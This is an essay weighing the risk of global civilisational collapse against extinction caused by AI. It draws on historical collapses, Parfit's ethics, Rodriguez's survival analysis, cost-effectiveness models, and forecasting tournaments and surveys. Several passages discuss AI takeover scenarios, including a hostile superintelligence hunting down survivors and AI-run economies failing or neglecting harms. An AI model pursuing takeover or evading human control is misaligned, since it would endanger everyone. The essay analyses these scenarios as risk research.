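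Past collapses were also less deadly than you might think from the ruins. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but the eastern half of its empire lasted another thousand years, and a peasant in Spain might barely have noticed the fall of the western half. In Somalia, ten years after the government fell in 1991, 30% fewer mothers died in childbirth and infant mortality had fallen by 24%. Most measures of welfare had improved even compared with neighbouring countries.

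Nobody knows how typical this was. Archaeologists have trouble telling whether the people of an abandoned city died or moved to the countryside, because farmers leave few remains. Most surviving written accounts come from the rich, who had the most to lose. *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Peace Magazine's review of the book, notes that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the record. Some may have been better off without their rulers, and others may have starved.

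Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be far worse than past ones. More than half of humanity lives in cities, which past collapses tended to hit hardest. Two-thirds of the world's food energy comes from wheat, rice and maize, and about 10,000 nuclear warheads are stockpiled. He told Carrington (2025), in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, that nobody can put a date on doomsday but that humanity will most likely bring about its own end. A reviewer for the New Zealand news site Scoop quoted Kemp's remark that past collapses were regional and one today would be global. The reviewer objected to drawing any lessons about humanity's future from its past.

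That goes too far, but the comparison with AI does have a weakness. The collapse people fear most is global, and no global collapse has ever happened. The nearest precedent is probably the end of the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BCE, which left most of the world untouched. Anyone who dismisses extinction by AI because it is unprecedented should dismiss global collapse for the same reason. If they instead argue that collapse is a danger because of how nuclear weapons and food supplies work, they are reasoning about causes, as existential-risk researchers do about AI. Kemp himself includes uncontrolled AI among the threats that could bring down the modern world.

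### Estimates for war, disease and climate

Published figures for these dangers rarely refer to collapse as Kemp defines it. The probabilities in Grilo's nuclear estimate imply a 0.055% chance each year, or 0.55% over a decade, of a nuclear war that leaves the world with too little food for everyone. Such a war could well cause a global collapse, but it might not.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in ten for AI. His estimates don't cover a collapse followed by recovery, which is presumably much more likely than an existential catastrophe from any of the first three.

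The evidence about climate mostly concerns the planet rather than its governments. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment of 16 tipping elements, parts of the climate system where change keeps itself going once warming passes a threshold. Six are highly likely to tip at 1.5–2°C of warming, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. This is a good reason to expect serious damage, but it doesn't show how likely societies are to fail to cope.

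Researchers disagree about how many people a pandemic would have to kill before civilisation collapsed. Some expect collapse after the loss of half the population or fewer, because modern supply chains are efficient but fragile. One expert told Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote a detailed analysis of whether humanity would survive a collapse, that the world economy might fail if 40% of people had died or stopped working. Rodriguez and most of the experts she consulted thought that if a pandemic killed half of humanity, the survivors would keep food, water and power running in at least some regions.

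No pandemic or war on record has killed close to half of humanity. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the 14th century. Most European kingdoms survived it, but unlike modern states, they didn't depend on electricity.

### Probability and severity

Even if a global collapse is much more likely than extinction, it may be the smaller danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a collapse that kills a tenth of humanity. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

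0.10 × 800 million = 80 million

A 1% chance that everyone dies also gives 80 million expected deaths. The table compares this hypothetical collapse with several probabilities of extinction over the same decade.

| Event | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse that kills a tenth of humanity | 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| Extinction, at Hubinger's lower limit | 10% | 8 billion | 800 million |
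| Extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Extinction, at Grilo's figure for all causes | 0.0001% | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Extinction, at an astronomically low figure | 10^-12 | 8 billion | 0.008 |

Collapse is the greater danger in the last two rows, and extinction is the greater danger in Hubinger's. Which row is right depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, and the history of Rome has no bearing on that. The comparison is therefore unnecessary for someone already convinced that the chance is one in a trillion, and it gives someone who puts it at 10% no reason to change that estimate.

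Collapse and extinction would both do harm beyond the deaths they cause. The survivors of a collapse might live in misery for generations, which would make collapse worse than it appears in the table. Extinction would also prevent any later generations from existing.

### Parfit's last one per cent

Parfit (1984) asks readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, although the worse one kills only one more person in every hundred.

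His reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's possible history were a single day, the first 5,000 years would take up less than half a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild, and the rest of that history could still happen.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they could expect the greatest achievements in these to come in the future.

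At the present rate of 140 million births a year, 1.4 × 10^17 people would be born over a billion years, about 17 million times as many as are alive now. Rendall, a scholar at the University of Nottingham, cites a lower estimate, that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%. On that view, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is about as bad as the certain death of 99% of humanity.

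Most people don't share Parfit's view. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) reports on a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They agreed that humanity should prevent its extinction, but didn't consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but that humanity recovered from. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. So part of the disagreement with Parfit comes from not thinking about the future, but some people still disagree after considering it.

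They have respectable reasons. *Parfit's Puzzle* (Kitcher, 2000) explains that if the value of a world is the sum of what makes its people's lives worth living, then ten billion people with excellent lives would be worse than a vastly larger population whose lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and admitted that he had failed to find a theory that both avoided it and solved several related problems. This is a serious difficulty for the utilitarian version of his argument. The version based on science, art and justice doesn't require adding up lives, but it is much harder to turn into a number like a million.

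Another common objection is that people who never exist can't lose anything. Parfit's answer uses what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy, which changes where people live and whom they marry, and therefore which children are born. Centuries later the policy causes a disaster. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy, so the risky one was not worse for them, yet choosing it still seems wrong. This is a good reason to think that the quality of future lives matters, whoever lives them, but a weaker reason to think that we must make sure there are any. Adams (1989) strongly disagreed with Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics, and thought that some of his paradoxes about the distant future had solutions Parfit hadn't considered.

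The loss from extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over a century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about 600 years, with total births in that time of about ten times the present population. A factor of ten still makes extinction much worse than a collapse that kills 99%, but it is far less than the factor of 17 million, which depends on the danger mostly passing.

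None of these objections makes extinction a small matter. The eight billion deaths in the table above still count, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

### From collapse to extinction

Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument should worry about collapse mainly because humanity might not survive it or recover from it. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. She considered three disasters. For each, she assumed that food, water, power and government then failed worldwide for more than six months, and asked whether people would die out within about a generation.

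| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive ruin, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only if the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. Survivors could live for a year or more on stored food and goods in shops while they learned to farm. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them could carry on. A population of 100 to 1,000 may be enough to repopulate the Earth. For example, the roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

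Scattered survivors also have an advantage in numbers. If there are n separate groups, each has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is q^n. Suppose eight million people survive, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. Then

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. With only eight groups of a million, the chance would be 92%, but it is hard to believe that a group of a million would almost certainly die out.

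The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a long worldwide harvest failure, kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez recognises this, and thinks droughts and local epidemics would not strike every group at once. A hostile superintelligence searching for survivors would threaten all of them, so her reassuring results don't apply to that case.

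There is also some evidence that people cope badly without the systems they are used to. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, although the local Inuit lived well. Rodriguez calls her work a first step and spent only five to ten hours on one important part of it. She excluded slower routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

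Societies often recover, but not always in the same place. Many later kingdoms imitated Rome, but nobody revived Cahokia, a city of 10,000–15,000 near the Mississippi, after people abandoned it. The survivors of a global collapse would have no healthy neighbours to copy or trade with, and much of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone. But they would know that electricity and vaccines were possible, and would have millions of books and machines to study.

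These considerations make extinction through collapse look unlikely, though not astronomically so. Suppose a global collapse has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, and direct extinction by AI has a chance of one in a million. Collapse is then the greater extinction risk if more than one collapse in 100,000 would cause extinction. But if the chance of extinction by AI is 1%, more than one collapse in ten would have to cause extinction for collapse to be the greater risk, which is far more than Rodriguez's analysis suggests.

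AI could also cause a collapse. Growiec and Prettner describe a future in which AI runs an economy full of machines that people can't operate or understand, and then the AI stops working. People would have to rebuild with their own labour and whatever technology they could recover, perhaps during violent conflict. In another of their scenarios, an AI economy grows so fast that side effects such as pollution and the loss of any purpose for people build up, and the AI doesn't correct them.

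Collapse and AI are connected dangers, so someone who fears collapse has an extra reason to care about AI. Collapse could also affect AI development. A collapse that stopped computer chip production would delay superintelligence, while the fear of war might lead governments to build it faster and less carefully.

### When a risk is small enough to ignore

One way to judge whether a risk is worth acting on is by the cost of reducing it. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, collected several people's standards for how much existential risk a dollar should remove. The median was 2.17 × 10^-13. If that is a reduction in the chance of extinction, and only the eight billion people now alive count, a dollar would save 0.0017 lives on average, or one life for about $580, which would be an excellent use of money.

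But this figure assumes that the risk is fairly large. At that rate, $4.6 million would eliminate a total risk of one in a million, which is implausibly cheap. A more natural assumption is that each dollar removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is. If the people who set these standards had a total risk of about 10% in mind, then at one in a million the same work would cost 100,000 times as much per life, or about $58 million. Whether the research is worth funding therefore depends on how large the risk is.

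Some people avoid this conclusion by counting future generations. In Grilo's example, the future contains 1.4 × 10^52 lives on average, so a dollar saves 3 × 10^39 of them. Reducing almost any risk of extinction would then deserve more money than any other cause.

He rejects that calculation because it assumes that avoiding extinction soon makes an astronomically good future more likely. A project that prevents extinction by 2050, he says, might only mean that the last person dies a little later. He expects most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than early extinction, just as a pen missing from a desk is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars. If the effect of a project falls exponentially with the value v of the future, its contribution is proportional to

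v × e^(−v)

For v = 1.4 × 10^52 this is practically zero.

The formula proves less than it seems to, because its result depends on the unit used for v. Grilo measures v in single lives, which assumes that the effect falls by nearly two-thirds with every additional life the future contains. If he measured v in units of 10^52 lives, the same formula would give about 0.35, which is not negligible, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one unit over the other.

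In a reply to Grilo, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the simpler objection that preventing a death usually adds many years to a person's life, unless something else would have killed them soon afterwards. Another reader gave the example of a healthy 22-year-old who must make a dangerous week-long journey by raft to escape a desert island. If she survives the week, she can expect to live for decades. Humanity is in a similar position if the danger from superintelligence would pass once people had survived its arrival. Grilo is right that nobody can take this for granted, but he hasn't shown that it is unlikely. He also guesses that if AI replaced humanity, it would probably be a suitable successor, but many people would find little consolation in that.

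The philosopher Richard Chappell argues for action without relying on astronomical numbers. He says that nothing in principle prevents people from building a superintelligence, and that nobody can be sure it is more than a decade away. In his view, even a 1% chance that within ten years we will develop technology we can't be confident of surviving is a credible risk that deserves urgent investigation and precautions.

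One reader replied that the chance in any particular decade is far below 1%, since rapid early progress in a field is weak evidence of when it will reach its final goal. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do, and the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would hit an obstacle and still have given rapid success a 1% chance. He also thought superintelligence was more likely to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress than in an average one. Given the progress since then, 1% looks like a conservative estimate.

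The reader also objected that AI risk already gets plenty of attention and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. This objection is better, because precautions are worth taking only if they work. But it can't apply equally to every precaution. Researchers can already study whether existing models deceive their users, and governments can prepare to stop a dangerous project before anyone starts one.

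Chappell's 1% is the probability of the technology, not of extinction. If the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. For the risk to be as low as Grilo's one in a million over the decade, that chance would have to be one in 10,000. Grilo's argument about the distant future therefore does not answer Chappell's. To answer it, Grilo needs both his low estimate of the risk and his view that money does more good elsewhere.

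### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner also use their model of a benevolent planner to calculate how large a risk of extinction would be acceptable for the sake of faster economic growth. Let W₀ be the total wellbeing that people can expect without an AI takeover, and W₁ the total if an AI takes over and treats them well. If the takeover has a chance p of killing everyone at once, and being dead counts as zero, the planner should accept it only if

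(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − W₀/W₁. They assume the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 30% with one, and the planner gives wellbeing 3% less weight for each year further in the future. The result then depends on θ, a measure of how quickly extra wealth stops adding to wellbeing.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
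| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how people treat risk to their own consumption. With that value, wellbeing has an upper limit, and ordinary growth already brings people close to it. Explosive growth adds only about 0.3% to the total, so it justifies at most a 0.28% chance of losing everything.

The estimates of Hubinger and Musk are far above this 0.28% limit, and LeCun's 0.01% is below it. The result is a strong objection to people who build AI while putting the chance of disaster at 10%, but a sceptic can accept it without changing their mind. The result also leaves out any lives that AI might save from other dangers. If superintelligence would remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction from other causes, the acceptable risk would rise to about 1.3%. Someone very worried about other catastrophes might therefore have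 a reason to take more risk with AI, if AI would prevent those catastrophes.

They also calculate that even with θ at 1, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid a risk they describe as consistent with LeCun's low estimate. That description is misleading, because LeCun's figure is 200 times lower than the risk they used. Their calculation assumes that once an AI has taken over, there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, or about 2% in total.

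### Whether talk of extinction crowds out nearer harms

People who fear collapse often share Melanie Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms. Swoboda and colleagues set out the version about AI's present harms, which holds that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future dangers, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

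They find little evidence that this happens. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A 2023 analysis found that Google searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown while interest in existential risk rose.

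This is enough to reject the claim that talk of extinction has made people forget about present harms. Such talk could still be distracting, because attention to those harms might have grown faster without it. One governor's decisions are also weak evidence about politics in general. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

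A single researcher or donor can't avoid the trade-off, because an hour or dollar spent on one risk can't be spent on another. This applies to preventing nuclear war as much as to AI safety, so the trade-off alone isn't an argument against either.

Some measures would reduce both dangers. Kemp thinks it is short-sighted to treat nuclear weapons, climate change and AI as separate problems, because competition between states and companies drives all of them. He notes that diplomats in the 1980s worked to cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80%, but that didn't prevent new arms races in algorithms and drones. If he is right, an agreement that slowed the race to build superintelligence could also make war less likely, so people who disagree about which danger is greater could still support it.

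## What forecasts, surveys and bets show

Someone who can't settle these arguments might rely on AI experts, or on superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting other things. AI experts typically put the chance of extinction at a few per cent, and superforecasters put it below half a per cent. Very few people in either group give an astronomically low figure.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

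In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chances of various disasters. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters. They spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

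| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The data journalist Amanda Shendruk reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that specialists in existential risk had the highest median estimate of any group, 4.75%.

If humanity were extinct by 2100, nobody could reward the forecasters who had predicted it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In earlier trials, on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it works only if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. Where there is little evidence, a forecaster can score well by guessing the group's prejudices.

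The months of argument changed few minds. In a follow-up study, the institute found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. For example, a person who expects the world to carry on much as before may doubt any scenario that ends in extinction, whatever they learn about AI models. So the gap between the superforecasters' lower figure and the experts' higher one doesn't seem to come from facts the experts had missed or from technical knowledge they could pass on.

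Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, looked at the individual answers. Of the 163 people who estimated the risk from AI, seven answered exactly zero, and six of those were superforecasters. A probability of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Grilo called such answers unreasonable and supposed that the seven meant something astronomically low. The lowest answer above zero was equivalent to 1.28 × 10^-13 a year, or about one in 100 billion for the period from 2023 to 2100.

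One in twenty of the non-zero answers was roughly one in a million or lower for the whole period. Including those who answered zero, about one forecaster in eleven thought the risk was that low. Although entering a number in a tournament is much easier than defending it, these answers show that some people do believe the probability is tiny.

The forecasters' 95th-percentile estimate of the yearly risk was 489,000 times their 5th-percentile estimate, whereas switching between the usual ways of averaging the answers changed the result by a factor of at most 22. The choice of forecasters therefore matters much more than the choice of average. The median estimate of the risk from AI was about ten times the median for nuclear war, but at the 5th percentile, the estimate for nuclear war was seven times the one for AI.

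### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led a series of much larger surveys, in which researchers spend a few minutes answering questions instead of months arguing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. All had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

Researchers answering one survey question estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

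These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. The question had no deadline. It also included futures in which people survive but lose all power, so a researcher could answer 5% and still put the chance of extinction at 1%.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of surveys like this. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Asking how likely the first milestone was by given dates, instead of when it would reach given probabilities, doubled the expected wait from 17 years to 34. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap between the task and occupation forecasts to framing. It also warns that such surveys may include too many researchers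 who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

The answers about extinction varied much less. Respondents saw different versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the median answer was 5% for every version except one, where it was 10%. The median was still 5% when the question covered only the next hundred years. This consistency is reassuring in one way, but it also suggests that many respondents use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The *FAQ* mentions a related concern, that people with little practice using probabilities may say 5% when they mean 0.01% or even 0.000001%.

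Some respondents probably did that, and if most had, the survey would overstate their worry by several orders of magnitude. But the share of respondents who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question, and probably few of them meant one in a million.

Non-response could also bias the survey. Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and about 15% replied. If those worried about AI were more likely to reply, the median would be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor count non-response among the survey's serious weaknesses.

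Grace has good evidence that this wasn't the main cause of the 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%. One known bias lowered the figure, because researchers who had studied in Asia tended to see more danger and replied less often.

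None of this shows what the other 85% think. But even if all of them put the risk at zero, about 1,400 published AI researchers, or 7% of everyone invited, would still have put it at 5% or more. A sceptic can therefore doubt that the median describes the whole field, but can't say that only a handful of researchers are worried.

Kestin and Soares show how much a survey's result can depend on who answers it. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and 89 members of the audience answered a similar question before and after it. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk, roughly ten times the researchers' figure, and in the 60–80% range afterwards. Part of the gap may be due to the wording, because the audience had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. But people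 who chose to attend a talk on that book are not a random sample.

Newer surveys provide less evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. Over 1,000 researchers answered the next round of Grace's survey in December 2024, and the results came out in 2026. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since someone could want a slowdown because of a 50% risk of extinction, a 1% risk or an unrelated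 concern.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new source of estimates, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They give less than a 0.5% chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. Killing everyone would include killing a billion people, so these are upper limits on the chance of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is well above them. The limits are consistent with both a one-in-a-trillion chance and a 4% chance by 2050.

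### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, and have done much worse on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

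The table shows some of the misses. Todd includes his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
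| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right about that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly AI can catch up with a forecast. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both medians with more than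 seven months of the year left.

Superforecasters' views on AI have since moved closer to the experts'. In 2025 the institute asked both groups to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. When it asked again nine months later, the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median forecast in both groups is now an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

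This may affect the 0.38% estimate that superforecasters gave in 2022. Growiec and Prettner reproduced that figure in an example that assumes a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives. If we raise the 20% to 80% and keep the rest of their example the same, the estimate becomes 1.5%. The superforecasters may never have reasoned this way, and the institute's update gives no new figure for extinction. But anyone whose estimate was low because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

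### Why a good record on progress isn't enough

If someone who gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving becomes certain that it will, that change alone makes their estimate of extinction risk only five times higher. The estimate also depends on what a superintelligence would do, and no forecaster has a track record on that question. Two people could both have predicted every benchmark score correctly since 2022 while one gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other gave one in 100,000. We couldn't tell from anything that has happened so far which of them was right.

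The people with the best record in Todd's comparison also disagree about the danger. According to Shendruk, Sam Altman of OpenAI says only that the risk is above zero, while Amodei puts it at 10–25%.

Two forecasts offer some evidence on how far skill at one kind of question carries over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a description of 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents that act on their own, and he was close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, and was mostly wrong about both. *AI 2027*, which he helped to write, has been roughly right about the technology so far, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by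 mid-2026 was wrong.

Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can predict AI capabilities by extending a steady trend, but politics and culture rarely follow one. The chance of extinction depends on capabilities and also on how societies respond. Governments might ban dangerous systems or race to build them, and benchmark scores don't show which they will do. Good technical forecasters are therefore less reliable about extinction than about capabilities, whether they put the risk high or low.

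AI forecasters have a similar limitation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Whether everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence is a conditional question. Human and AI forecasters have also kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

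### Whether to use numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none works for extinction by AI.

An inductive estimate comes from similar past events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids this way because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get bigger, and can use nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle superintelligence. A subjective estimate relies on the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

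Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record, which people often use to decide whom to trust, could show who is right about a very rare event. They imagine two forecasters answering questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, but answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Their answers therefore differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point.

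If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the difference in their average scores is around ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes severely. Luck makes the average score over N questions vary by about 1/√N. To see the difference through the luck, we need

1/√N < ε², or N > 1/ε⁴

With ε at 1%, that is 100 million questions. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it is about a trillion.

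The calculation is right, but it depends on the rare events being mixed in with thousands of common ones. Suppose a tournament asked only about 500 unrelated rare events, and one forecaster gave each a 1% chance while another gave each a one-in-a-million chance. The first forecaster's estimates would imply a 0.7% chance that none of the events happens, while the second's would imply that this is almost certain. If none happened, the tournament would therefore help identify forecasters who habitually exaggerate rare dangers. Concluding that they also exaggerate the danger from superintelligent AI would require a further assumption.

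Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that estimates of the risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. They don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want governments to restrict AI.

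Grace replies that every policy on AI, including leaving it alone, relies on someone's guess about the future. She prefers the guesses of thousands of informed people to those of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim the guesses are reliable, and thinks they are often a better reason to investigate than to act on the exact figures.

Other defenders of forecasting say that numbers are clearer than words like "negligible", which people understand very differently. Numbers also reveal contradictions. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million can't consistently see a 1% chance of an AI-caused blackout that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand, because those figures already imply a risk of at least one in 100,000. A sceptic who had only said "very unlikely" wouldn't notice the problem.

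Changes in a forecast can also give useful warning. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars but a much weaker one for forecasting superintelligence, because forecasters had many past invasions to learn from and could see troops gathering at the border.

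Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about what states should do than about what people should believe. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial views that reasonable people can reject, and they don't object to academic forecasts of existential risk. Someone could accept all this and still be frightened. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader reasonably asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

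### The autumn criticisms of p(doom)

Hubinger's post revived these complaints in September 2026. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and said that averaging many baseless figures only produces another one. She is right that averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, but it does remove errors that differ from person to person, which were common in the tournament.

Harford, an economist and columnist, objects mainly to how people use p(doom) estimates. He says people often make forecasts as small talk, or to get attention and build a reputation, and he thinks AI companies have attracted attention that should go to pandemics and nuclear war. He also argues that even an accurate forecast may be useless, and gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully predicted world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes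 or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two people who agree on a p(doom) of 10% may not have discussed how the disaster would happen or how to prevent it.

Harford includes stopping AI from killing everyone among the subjects that deserve serious discussion, and he doesn't say the risk is tiny. His complaint would apply equally to a conversation that went no further than an estimate of one in a trillion.

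Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker objects that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison makes the estimate sound ridiculous, but it isn't evidence against it, because Rubio's chances have nothing to do with AI. The two forecasts do differ in that a bet on the nomination will be won or lost by a known date, whereas Alexander, as Pinker notes, gives no date for extinction.

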